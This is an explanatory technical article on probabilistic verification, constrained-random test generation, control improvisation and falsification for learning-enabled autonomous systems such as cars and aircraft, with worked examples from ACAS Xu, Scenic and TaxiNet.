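# Probabilistic verification and constrained-random simulation for autonomous systems that cannot be exhaustively proved safe

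## Why can a learning-enabled autonomous system rarely be proved safe outright?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs in device drivers and security holes in ordinary software. At its strongest, it produces an exhaustive proof, which shows that a property holds for every behaviour a model allows, including those nobody thought to test. Such a proof would be valuable for cars, drones and robots, because their failures can kill people. But many of them are now learning-enabled systems, meaning that engineers trained at least one component from data (typically the part that turns camera images into a list of nearby objects), and exhaustive proofs of safety are rare for these systems. Researchers have therefore developed weaker kinds of evidence that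 keep some of the precision of formal methods. They generate random tests under formal constraints, bound the probability of failure statistically, or calculate it from a probabilistic model. How useful these methods are depends a good deal on which part of a proof can't be completed.

### System, environment, specification

A verifier is a program that searches for a proof, and it needs three inputs. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first circulated in 2016) labels them S, a model of the system; E, a model of its environment; and Φ, the specification, a precise mathematical statement of what the system must or must not do. The verifier outputs "yes" if S satisfies Φ when running in E, and "no" otherwise. A "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a trace (the recorded sequence of states in one run) that violates Φ.

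Take a car that must keep its distance from a pedestrian. S contains the camera, the trained detector, the software that plans and brakes, and the physics of the car. E contains the pedestrian, the road and the light. For Φ there is a ready-made formula, because Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a real autonomous car against one:

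G (dist > 2.5 m)

This is temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a trace changes over time. G stands for "globally", so the formula requires the distance to exceed 2.5 metres at every moment of the run. If the distances at successive seconds are 9.0, 6.2, 3.8, 2.4 and 3.1 metres, the trace violates the formula because the fourth reading is too low, even though the fifth is back above 2.5. The operator F means "at some point from now on", and metric temporal logic, the variant that Fremont and colleagues used, adds time limits to these operators. The formula G (pedestrian ahead → F[0,1] braking) requires the car to brake within one second whenever a pedestrian is ahead.

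A pedestrian who walks up to a parked car violates even the simple formula, through no fault of the car. Seshia and colleagues apply the requirement only to a moving vehicle, which gives G (speed > 0 → dist > 2.5 m).

### Where proof gets stuck

The first difficulty is modelling the environment. A device driver interacts with its environment through a narrow, documented interface, so an engineer can list every signal that might cross it and let the modelled environment do anything within that list. This model is over-approximate, meaning that it contains all the behaviour of the real environment and more, so a proof that holds for the model also holds in the real environment. A street has no such list, and Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone could even define all the variables that matter to a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone all the ways they might change.

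Allowing everything does not work either. Suppose the car drives at 10 metres per second past a pedestrian who stands 3 metres away on the pavement, and traffic in the next lane leaves no room to swerve. At a brisk walk of 1.5 metres per second, the pedestrian needs a third of a second to come within 2.5 metres. The car, braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, needs 1.25 seconds to stop. If E permits pedestrians to step out at any moment, the verifier will find this trace, and a similar one for every possible controller except one that never drives past people on a pavement. The counterexample is formally correct but useless, because it does not distinguish a good controller from a bad one. If E also set no limit on walking speed, it would allow pedestrians to cross the road in a millisecond. Seshia and colleagues expect so many spurious failures of this kind that verification loses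 its practical value.

The engineer can tighten E, say by assuming that nobody steps out when the car is closer than 15 metres. The proof may then succeed, but it holds only on streets where people behave that way. Seshia and colleagues suggest extracting such assumptions automatically and having the car monitor them as it drives, which they had managed only in simple cases. The engineer can instead weight behaviours by how likely they are. A sudden step into the road is then treated as rare and does not by itself decide the result, which becomes a probability. Control improvisation, a theory of generating random inputs under hard constraints, is one way to make this weighting precise.

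Perception causes a different problem, because the car has to estimate "dist" in the formula from pixels. To prove the detector correct, someone would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which images contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a definition, and with one there would be little need to train a network. Seshia and colleagues propose leaving the detector unspecified and specifying the behaviour of the whole car, as the distance formula does. That makes Φ easy to write, but the verifier must still work out what the detector will output in each scene, which requires a model of how scenes become images.

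The possible inputs are also too numerous to check one by one. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^1,800,000 different values, a number with about 4.3 million digits. If the component keeps learning after deployment, a proof about an earlier version may not apply to the current one.

Finally, the verification problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case of it. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, prove this for the question of whether a physical system repeatedly steered by a neural network can ever reach a given bad state. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are simple theoretical computers that hold a line number and two counters. Each instruction adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No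 algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program for such a machine ever stops. Schilling and Zimmermann construct a network with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers that carries out one instruction per pass, and their "physical system" only passes each output back as the next input. The loop reaches the bad state exactly when the program reaches its STOP line, so an algorithm that decided reachability would also decide whether any such program stops.

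This result applies to such systems as a class and doesn't rule out verifying particular ones. If the physics is simple enough, the problem is also decidable for any fixed number of steps. For one class of physical models, which includes some adaptive cruise controls, Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem is semi-decidable. A procedure will eventually find a path to the bad state if there is one, but on a safe system it may run forever without confirming safety. Verifying a single pass through a network is decidable but NP-complete, so the time that known algorithms need can grow exponentially in the worst case.

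### What verifiers can now prove about networks

Of these obstacles, researchers have made the most progress on the size of learned components. In 2017 Seshia and colleagues considered a network with thousands of parameters challenging to model, even after its training had stopped. The yearly neural network verification competition shows how much the tools have improved since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results on 3,373 questions in the main track, each consisting of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

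The leading tools combine two steps, bounding and splitting, which a network of two neurons can illustrate. Let the output be y = max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the property be y ≤ 1.5. The tool first computes bounds through the network. Each neuron's value lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which is too loose to prove the property. (The true maximum is 1, but bounding the neurons separately ignores that only one of them can be active at a time.) The tool then splits the problem into two cases. The first neuron outputs 0 when x ≤ 0, and the second outputs 0 when x ≥ 0, so y is at most 1 in both cases and the property is proved. With n neurons that could each be active or inactive, there may be 2^n cases, so tool designers put much of their effort into making the bounds tight enough to avoid splitting. The winner's linear bounds would prove the property in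 this example without any split.

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype used 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons and five inputs, to issue turn advisories. When researchers first checked the 186 standard properties of these networks, a single property took from seconds to days to check, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per property. They found that 139 hold and 47 fail. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

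Results are more mixed on networks closer to a car's. On a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO, with images of 52 by 52 pixels, the winner proved 66 of 72 properties. On traffic-sign classifiers, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the best tool found counterexamples to 36. The properties are also narrow. Most of those about images concern local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel in one picture changes by a small amount. In one benchmark the amount was 1/255 of the brightness range. Such a proof for the car's detector would cover one photograph of one pedestrian and near-copies of that photograph.

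Provable robustness also reduces accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list image classifiers trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One labels 83.54% of its test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify the correct answer against pixel changes of 2/255 for only 66.04%. For a network built to withstand changes of 8/255, the two figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

The proofs come from software, which has bugs. The organisers logged 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. On a set of 200 questions about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT returned "proved" every time, while the winner proved 123. The set leaves out most questions with counterexamples, so it is a poor test of whether the extra 77 proofs are sound. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the computer that runs the network rounds them.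 Still, the tools are getting easier to build. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to create the second-placed verifier in two months, and it settled 3,108 questions.

### From the network to the vehicle

One ACAS Xu property requires the network to command a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and closing in. Proving this property does not prove that the two aircraft will miss each other, because the turn changes the aircraft's position and therefore the network's next input, and this loop repeats every second, sometimes for minutes. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined this closed loop under generous assumptions: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

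Bak and Tran's method divides the possible states into a grid. It starts from the collision zone, where the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation left, and works backwards second by second through every state that could have led there. If a chain of states reaches back beyond the system's operating range of 60,760 feet, it describes a candidate collision, which they replayed on the original networks. They usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path, and the networks steered it back into that path.

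Bak and Tran did prove that a version of the system with rounded inputs is safe for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes of computing. At 964.1 feet per second, just below this range, the original networks produce a collision.

Other small closed loops can be verified. Some benchmarks in the 2026 competition build the physics into the network, so an ordinary network verifier can handle the loop. The winner settled all 80 questions about the stability of a simplified quadrotor, and all 12 about safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. But these controllers receive quantities such as position and speed as numbers, whereas the car in the example receives images. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) notes that few studies handle camera input directly. Most substitute something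 simpler, such as an approximate model of the perception component or a smaller network. The case studies in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) are Mountain Car, a textbook problem about driving up a hill, and a racing car at one-tenth scale. The proofs in that paper rely on a statistical bound on perception error.

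### Three claims about safety

When someone reports that a system "passed verification", the report may mean any of three things. For the car and the pedestrian they are:

1. No failure is possible. Every trace that S and E allow satisfies the distance formula.
2. The probability of failure is below a bound, at a stated confidence level. For instance, when test situations come from a given distribution, fewer than one run in a thousand violates the formula, at 95% confidence.
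3. The search found no failure. Somebody ran many tests, and none of them violated the formula.

The 95% in the second claim means that if engineers repeated the whole experiment many times, at least 95% of the repetitions would produce a correct bound. It does not mean that the car has a 95% chance of being safe, and it applies only to the distribution of situations the engineers chose.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding failures and estimating their probability as separate tasks, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other. A million runs without a failure support a claim about the probability of failure if engineers drew the situations independently from a stated distribution. If a search algorithm chose the situations while looking for failures, the same runs show only that the search found none,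 unless the analysis corrects for how the algorithm chose them.

ACAS Xu shows how much a claim of low failure probability can differ from a claim that no failure is possible. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters, in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft shared an altitude throughout, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they began at different altitudes and converged, the average over 100 batches was 0.07, or seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the batches contained none. An engineer who ran a single batch of this second kind would most likely have found no failure. She could have correctly claimed that the failure probability for such random encounters is below one in 100,000, but not that failure is impossible.

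## How does constrained-random simulation generate tests?

To bound a failure probability, an engineer has to define a distribution of test situations and draw tests from it. To do this with constrained-random simulation, the engineer specifies which inputs are legal, a program draws legal inputs at random, and a simulator runs the system on each. Chip designers made the method routine, and researchers later adapted it to cars and drones, where the inputs are streets and pedestrians instead of bits.

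### The testbench

Ballance's *Tackling Random Blind Spots with Strategy-Driven Stimulus Generation* describes tests for a circuit that sends packets over an Ethernet network. Each packet has six fields, including its format, total length and payload length. In SystemVerilog, a language for designing and testing chips, the engineer declares these fields as random variables and adds constraints on them. For example, if a packet has the standard Ethernet format and no tag, its total length must equal its payload length plus 14 bytes. A program called a constraint solver then picks random values that satisfy the constraints, and the simulator runs the circuit on the resulting packet.

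Assertions check whether the circuit behaves correctly during a run. They resemble the temporal-logic formulas for the car. For example, G (request → F[0,4] acknowledge) requires the circuit to acknowledge every request within four clock cycles. Coverage counters record which values and combinations the tests have exercised, so the engineer can see which remain untested.

The method needs a solver because guessing values and discarding the illegal ones would take too many attempts. The six fields allow about 103 billion combinations, and only 70,980 of them satisfy Ballance's constraints, so a random guess would be legal about once in 1.45 million attempts. Kitchen points out in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo Stimulus Generation for Constrained Random Simulation* that the method's efficiency depends on how fast the solver is and how its solutions are distributed.

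Constrained-random simulation is important enough to chip designers to be a major component of SystemVerilog, according to Nelson in *Improving Constrained Random Testing by Achieving Simulation Verification Goals through Objective Functions*. Siemens, which surveys the industry, counted it in 2020 among the techniques in fairly standard use on most chip projects. It doesn't guarantee a working chip. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of chip respondents reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version needed no redesign, down from 14.4% in 2024. Chips also fail for reasons that a logic simulator can't reveal, such as power consumption, so the figure doesn't measure this method alone.

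### Drawing evenly from the legal inputs

Nobody knows beforehand which inputs will expose a bug. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2014) infer in *Balancing Scalability and Uniformity in SAT Witness Generator* that every legal input is equally likely to expose one, and that the generator should therefore draw each with the same probability. An ordinary solver does not sample uniformly, because it is designed to find one solution quickly.

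A solver that makes random choices can still produce some legal tests more often than others. Suppose a signal may never be 1 in two successive clock cycles, and a test lasts four cycles. Eight strings are legal: 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 1000, 0101, 1001 and 1010. If a solver fills in the digits from left to right, flipping a fair coin whenever both values are legal, it produces 0000 with probability 1/16, because all four flips must come up 0. The string 1010 has probability 1/4, because each 1 forces the next digit to be 0 and only two flips are needed. A bug that only 0000 triggers would take 16 tests to find on average, compared with 8 if all the strings were equally likely. Starting a real solver from random seeds has a similar effect on a larger scale, and Chakraborty and colleagues note that the resulting distributions can be highly skewed.

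The solver can remove the skew by counting the legal strings that begin with each digit. Five begin with 0 and three begin with 1, so it should choose 0 with probability 5/8 and weight the later digits in the same way. But counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula (true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not") is believed to be much harder than finding one, and in practice the formulas can have hundreds of thousands of variables.

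UniGen, the sampler that Chakraborty and colleagues built, needs only a rough count of the solutions. It adds random parity constraints to the formula. For each constraint, UniGen picks about half the variables at random and requires the number of true ones among them to be odd or even. It also chooses between odd and even at random. On average, each constraint keeps half of the solutions. In the example, requiring an odd number of 1s among the first and third digits keeps 0010, 1000 and 1001 and removes the other five. If a formula has a million solutions, 14 or 15 constraints leave a random "cell" of about 40. UniGen lists every solution in the cell and picks one at random. If the cell is too large or too small, it tries a different number of constraints, and it reports failure after at most four attempts. In the experiments, an acceptable cell held between 26 and 62 solutions.

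Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, with those settings, every solution's probability is within a factor of about seven of the uniform value. A bug triggered by a single input therefore takes at most about seven times as many draws to find, on average, as it would with an exactly uniform sampler. UniGen did far better than this in practice. After four million draws from a formula with 16,384 solutions, its counts were almost indistinguishable from those of an exactly uniform sampler.

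Long parity constraints slow solvers down badly, so UniGen applies them only to a subset of variables that determines all the others. In the largest formula tested, 31 of 486,193 variables were enough, and the average parity constraint involved 16 variables instead of roughly 243,000. A single draw from that formula still took 13 minutes. In *On Parallel Scalable Uniform SAT Witness Generation*, Chakraborty, Fremont and colleagues (2015) made the method about 20 times faster on average, partly by taking several solutions from each cell. Solutions from the same cell are not fully independent. The researchers prove that this does little harm when the aim is to find bugs, but it would matter for a statistical bound that assumes independent draws.

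A proof about an algorithm also doesn't cover mistakes in the program that implements it. *Testing Uniform Random Samplers* (Zeyen, Cordy and colleagues, 2025) ran five statistical tests on seven samplers, using a pool of 195 formulas. Only UniGen3, a later version of UniGen, passed all five. SPUR, which also has a theoretical guarantee of uniformity, failed four. The pool contained only formulas from which UniGen3 could draw 1,000 samples within ten minutes, so its result may not carry over to harder ones. Earlier, *On Testing of Samplers* (2020) reported a test that rejected two samplers without guarantees on 68 and 62 of 72 benchmarks and accepted a version of UniGen on all 35 that it could handle. Tests of this kind compare a sampler with a reference that is supposed to be uniform, and Zeyen and colleagues point out that the reference has been SPUR.

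Even a perfectly uniform sampler may not produce the tests an engineer wants. In the Ethernet example, only 5,828 of the 70,980 legal packets have the standard Ethernet format, so a uniform sampler would use that format in just 8% of tests. Ballance gives an example with two variables, A and B, that range from 0 to 15, and a rule that B must be 0 whenever A exceeds 1. Of the 46 legal pairs, 32 have A equal to 0 or 1, so about 70% of uniform draws use just two of A's sixteen values. Choosing A first and then B makes A's values equally likely, but B is then 0 in 88% of tests. Ballance prefers to divide each variable's range into intervals and generate tests until every interval has come up. This gives more variety in each variable, but the tests are no longer uniformly distributed over the legal inputs.

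### Scenes instead of bits

The case for uniform draws is even weaker for cars. Positions and speeds are continuous, and a draw that is uniform in distance isn't uniform in time to impact, so "uniform" has no single meaning. Some traffic situations are also far more common than others, and the tests have to reflect this if the engineer wants to treat the share of failed tests as a probability of failure on the road. The engineer therefore needs to choose a distribution and state it.

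Scenic, a programming language that Daniel Fremont and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2019, exists for this purpose. Fremont, Kim and colleagues used it to write the situations in which they tested their autonomous car. A Scenic program describes a scenario, and each run of the program draws one concrete scene from it. In this one, a pedestrian steps out in front of the car:

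```
 1  param map = localPath('town.xodr')
 2  model scenic.domains.driving.model
 3  behavior StepOut(trigger):
 4      while (distance from self to ego) > trigger:
 5          wait
 6      take SetWalkingDirectionAction(self.heading), SetWalkingSpeedAction(1.5)
 7  ego = new Car
 8  spot = new OrientedPoint on visible ego.laneGroup.curb
 9  ped = new Pedestrian right of spot by Range(0.2, 1.5),
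10      facing 90 deg relative to spot.heading,
11      with behavior StepOut(Range(10, 25))
12  require (distance from ego to ped) > 30
```

Lines 1 and 2 load a road map and a library that defines cars, pedestrians, lanes and kerbs. Line 7 creates the car under test, conventionally named "ego". The line gives no position, so by default the library places the car at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The line also gives no behaviour, because the car's own software will drive it. Line 8 picks a random point on the kerb beside the car's lane, within the car's view. Line 9 puts a pedestrian on the pavement, 0.2 to 1.5 metres to the right of that point, and "Range" makes every distance in that interval equally likely. Line 10 turns the pedestrian 90 degrees to the left, towards the road.

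Lines 3 to 6 define what the pedestrian does during the simulation. At each time step, the behaviour compares the distance to the car with a trigger distance. While the car is further away, "wait" keeps the pedestrian standing for another step. Once the car is within the trigger distance, "take" sets the pedestrian walking forward at 1.5 metres per second. The timing therefore depends on how the car drives. Line 11 attaches this behaviour and draws the trigger distance from between 10 and 25 metres. The range matters because the car needs 6.25 metres to stop when braking hard from 10 metres per second. A lower limit of 5 metres would produce some tests that no controller could pass.

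Line 12 is a geometric constraint that keeps the two at least 30 metres apart at the start. Scenic's built-in constraints also prevent objects from overlapping and require the pedestrian to stand entirely on a pavement or crossing. Scenic enforces all of these by rejection. It draws a complete scene, checks it, and starts again if any constraint fails. Rejection was impractical for the Ethernet packets, but it works for many road scenes because their constraints are looser. If one scene in 20 is legal, Scenic needs 20 draws on average, and a draw usually takes far less computation than a simulation.

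Rejection preserves the relative probabilities of the legal scenes, but it can still shift the distribution in ways the engineer did not intend. More of the positions that line 9 allows are illegal on a narrow pavement, so narrow pavements will appear less often in the accepted scenes than in the raw draws. An engineer can also make a constraint soft. Writing "require[0.8]" in line 12 would require the constraint to hold with a probability of at least 80%. A search tool such as VerifAI can also draw the values itself and steer them towards failures.

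The car industry has a standard language for the same job, ASAM OpenSCENARIO DSL. ASAM (2026), the standards organisation behind it, released the current version, 2.2.0, on 19 March 2026, two years after version 2.1.0. For a while, the 1.x and 2.x versions of OpenSCENARIO were two parallel formats. As ASAM's *Backward compatibility* explains, the 1.x line is now a separate standard, OpenSCENARIO XML, and the two are incompatible. Chip testers will recognise some of the DSL's vocabulary, such as the word "keep", which also begins constraints in e, an older language for chip verification.

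Like Scenic, the DSL describes vehicles, pedestrians and their behaviour over time, and it is meant for proving grounds as well as simulators. For a safety claim, the main difference is how the two languages handle probabilities. ASAM's *Terms and definitions* defines a "logical scenario" as one that gives a range for some parameters instead of a fixed value. A range doesn't specify how likely each value is, so two test tools could sample the same range differently and report different failure rates for the same car. In Scenic, "Range(10, 25)" is a uniform distribution, so anyone who runs the program on the same map draws from the same distribution.

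### Control improvisation

An engineer may ask for a combination of realism and variety that the legal tests cannot supply. Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Control Improvisation*, worked out exactly when such a request can succeed. The idea came from programs that improvise jazz. A melody has to obey the harmonic rules of the style, it should usually resemble a given tune, and it should vary from one performance to the next. Generating tests has the same structure. Let I be the set of legal strings and A the subset of I that the engineer prefers. An improviser is a random generator that meets three conditions:

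- Hard constraint: every string it produces is in I.
- Soft constraint: the string is in A with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Randomness: every string in I has a probability between λ and ρ.

The eight strings can describe a car ahead that brakes (1) or doesn't (0) in each of four seconds, never twice in a row. The engineer wants the car to brake exactly once in at least 75% of the tests, and no string to have a probability above 0.2. So ε = 0.25, ρ = 0.2, and λ = 0 because there is no lower limit. Four of the eight strings contain exactly one 1. Giving each of these a probability of 0.1875 and each of the others 0.0625 works, because 4 × 0.1875 = 0.75, the total is 1, and no string exceeds 0.2.

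Stricter requests fail for different reasons. A cap of 0.1 is impossible because the probabilities of the eight strings would add up to at most 0.8, which is less than 1. A cap of 0.15 allows a total of 1, but it limits the four preferred strings to a combined 0.6 when they need 0.75. A minimum of 0.07 per string is also impossible, because the four strings outside A would need at least 0.28 and the soft constraint leaves them only 0.25.

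Fremont and colleagues prove that nothing else can go wrong. An improviser exists exactly when

1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ,  |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ  and  |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ,

where |I| and |A| are the numbers of strings in the two sets, and the conditions with λ drop out when λ is 0. The proof also provides the generator. It flips a biased coin to choose between A and the rest of I, and then picks uniformly within the chosen set. The coin favours A as much as the cap allows, which in the example gives 0.2 to each preferred string and 0.05 to each of the others.

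Scenic's ordinary and soft requirements correspond to the first two constraints, but Scenic does not enforce the third. It could not do so directly with continuous positions, because any exact scene has probability zero. The theory covers finite strings, so an engineer who wants its guarantee for a street scene must first divide space and time into steps.

Checking the conditions requires counting strings, and how hard that is depends on how the engineer writes the constraints. One option is a deterministic finite automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol and moves between a fixed number of states, with exactly one possible move for each symbol. The rule against adjacent 1s needs only three states. If both constraints are written this way, Fremont and colleagues' method can decide whether an improviser exists, and build it, in polynomial time. If either automaton may choose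 between several moves for the same symbol, the problem becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a Boolean formula. It is also #P-hard with several soft constraints, such as mostly dry roads and mostly daylight, even if the automata are deterministic.

The problem is also #P-hard when the constraints are Boolean formulas, but Fremont and colleagues give an approximate method for that case, based on samplers like UniGen. It meets the hard and soft constraints exactly but loosens the cap on each test's probability from ρ to ρ(1 + ε)(1 + τ), where τ is the sampler's tolerance. UniGen needs a τ above 6.84 here, so with ε = 0.25 the guaranteed cap is nearly ten times the requested one. With only eight braking patterns, the requested cap must be at least 1/8, so the guaranteed cap would exceed 1 and have no effect. If the engineer asks for at most one in a million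 per test, a guarantee of ten in a million is still useful.

The generator described so far fixes the whole string in advance, whereas other road users react to what they see. In *Reactive Control Improvisation*, Fremont and Seshia (2018) have the generator and an opponent take turns choosing symbols, and require the hard constraint, the soft constraint and the cap to hold whatever the opponent does. The size of I no longer determines whether this is possible, because the opponent can steer away from most of the strings in it. Fremont and Seshia replace size with "width", the number of different strings in a set that the generator can keep possible against every opponent. The width is the sum of the widths of the available options when the generator chooses, and the smallest of them when the opponent chooses.

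Suppose the generator chooses the first and third digits of the braking pattern, and an opponent who obeys the same rule chooses the second and fourth. If the generator starts with 1, the opponent must answer 0, and the generator can then choose either digit, which gives it two ways to continue. If it starts with 0, the opponent can answer 1, which forces the next digit to be 0 and leaves one way. The width is therefore 3, although there are eight legal strings. With this width, no cap below 1/3 is possible. A cap of 0.2, for example, would need a width of at least 5.

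Larger problems can allow far more variety. Fremont and Seshia built a planner for a simulated patrol drone that has 30 moves on a 7-by-7 grid to visit four locations without hitting a second, possibly hostile drone. With probability at least 3/4, it must not visit any of the four twice. The lowest cap that their algorithm could achieve on the probability of each route was 2.2 × 10⁻¹², so the patrol drone has at least about 450 billion possible routes whatever the second drone does, provided that the second drone stays out of five cells in the middle of the grid. The algorithm runs in polynomial time for deterministic automata. For specifications in temporal logic, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so in practice the running time can grow exponentially, but finding even one safe strategy without randomness is already that hard.

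## How are failures searched for, and what does test coverage show?

Constrained-random simulation draws each test without using the results of earlier ones. If the system passes most tests, the engineer learns little from each run, and a single run in a detailed simulator can take minutes. Falsification, a search for a run that violates the specification, uses earlier results to choose tests that are more likely to fail. Coverage-driven verification, a method from chip design, directs tests towards categories of situations no test has reached yet. Both methods find faults, but neither estimates the probability of failure.

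### From a requirement to a number

A bare pass or fail gives a search little to work with, because it doesn't show how close a passing run came to failing. Falsification tools therefore compute a robustness value, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. The size of the number is the margin. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard rules, which build the value up from the parts of the formula:

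- A comparison such as dist > 2.5 has the value dist − 2.5 at each moment.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two values, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- G takes the smallest value over the run, and F takes the largest.

In the earlier example, the pedestrian's distances were 9.0, 6.2, 3.8, 2.4 and 3.1 metres. Subtracting 2.5 gives margins of 6.5, 3.7, 1.3, −0.1 and 0.6, and the robustness of G (dist > 2.5) is the smallest of these, −0.1. If the fourth distance were 2.6 metres, the robustness would be +0.1 and the car would pass. But a slightly faster pedestrian might make it fail, so similar tests are worth trying next.

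The version for a moving car, G (speed > 0 → dist > 2.5), takes the larger of −speed and dist − 2.5 at each moment, because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". This compares metres per second with metres. When a formula mixes very different scales, such as engine speed in thousands and road speed in tens, one quantity can hide changes in the other. Some tools modify the definition to prevent this.

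An optimiser then looks for the test with the lowest robustness and stops once the value is negative. In one of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' examples, a simulated car with an automatic gearbox must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Each test has ten numbers that set the throttle at seven moments and the brake at three. With full throttle at the first three moments and none afterwards, the car peaks at about 119.6 within the 20 seconds, and the robustness is +0.42. With full throttle throughout, the robustness is −0.21, which is a violation.

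The minimum and maximum operations put kinks in the robustness function, and tools usually treat the simulator as a black box, so they use optimisers that don't need gradients, as *D4+* (2025) notes. Simulated annealing makes small changes to a test and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of tests from a distribution, keeps those with the lowest robustness, and shifts the distribution towards them. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next test where the model predicts low robustness or is very uncertain. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) lists these methods alongside path-planning algorithms, which tend to work well on systems with many state variables.

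### Comparing the searches

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues replaced the optimiser with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. Its prompt contained the formula, the names of the inputs and the results of the ten most recent tests. They compared the model with the best tools from a 2025 falsification competition on 21 requirements for five simulated systems. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement. An attempt could use up to 1,500 simulations in the competition, but only 100 with the language model.

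The language model came first or tied for first on 14 of the 21 requirements. On six of them, its first test violated the requirement in all ten attempts. Much of this comes from the input names, since anyone who knows that one input is the throttle and another the brake can guess how to break a speed limit. A smaller model given the names and the formula needed 1.4 simulations on average to break the speed limit of 120, but without them it needed 25.2 and failed in one attempt out of ten.

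The language model was also less reliable than the best conventional tool. It never found a violation of four of the requirements. Two of these concern the car's gear, which is a whole number, so the robustness stays flat over large regions and gives the search no direction. FReaK, which builds and searches a simpler mathematical model of the system, was the best competition tool on 20 requirements and succeeded in every attempt on all 20. The benchmarks are control problems, so the ranking may not hold for driving simulators with cameras.

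Uniform random sampling found violations in all ten attempts on 12 of the 21 requirements, but it found none on six, including the speed limit. Up to 15,000 random combinations of throttle and brake never took the car past 120 within the time limit, although flooring the accelerator does so at once.

### VerifAI and the taxiing aircraft

In 2019 Dreossi, Fremont, Ghosh and four colleagues published VerifAI, a toolkit that applies falsification to learning-enabled systems. The engineer first defines a space of features, such as positions, colours and weather, often with a Scenic program. A sampler picks a point in this space, a simulator runs the whole system under those conditions, and a monitor computes the robustness of the trace. Passive samplers ignore this score, while active ones, such as those based on the cross-entropy method, use it to pick the next point.

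VerifAI varies the features of a scene rather than its pixels, so the failures it finds are scenes that could occur. In one test, a car had to change lanes when its neural network estimated that some traffic cones were less than 15 metres away. The search varied the positions of the objects, the colour of a broken-down car, and the test car's speed and reaction time. It found a scene in which the network mistook an orange broken-down car for the cones, so the test car changed lanes too early and crashed.

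*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes using VerifAI to improve a system as well as test it. The system was TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline, and a conventional controller does the steering. Boeing did not say which images it had trained the network on, so the Berkeley researchers did not know in advance where the gaps in its training might be.

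Each test varied six parameters: two coordinates for the starting position, the heading, the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. The specification, F[0,10] G (offset ≤ 1.5 m), required the aircraft to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

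Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them. TaxiNet met the specification in 55.2% of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The researchers plotted the robustness against each parameter and found that TaxiNet did badly in dim early-morning light. It also veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

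The results fluctuated on cloudless afternoons. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed tests with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so all the failures came from the network.

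Fremont and colleagues then trained new networks on fresh images from Scenic programs, using as many images as Boeing had:

| Training images | Runs that met the specification | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the program used for testing | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread scenes from the same program | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra scenes near the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

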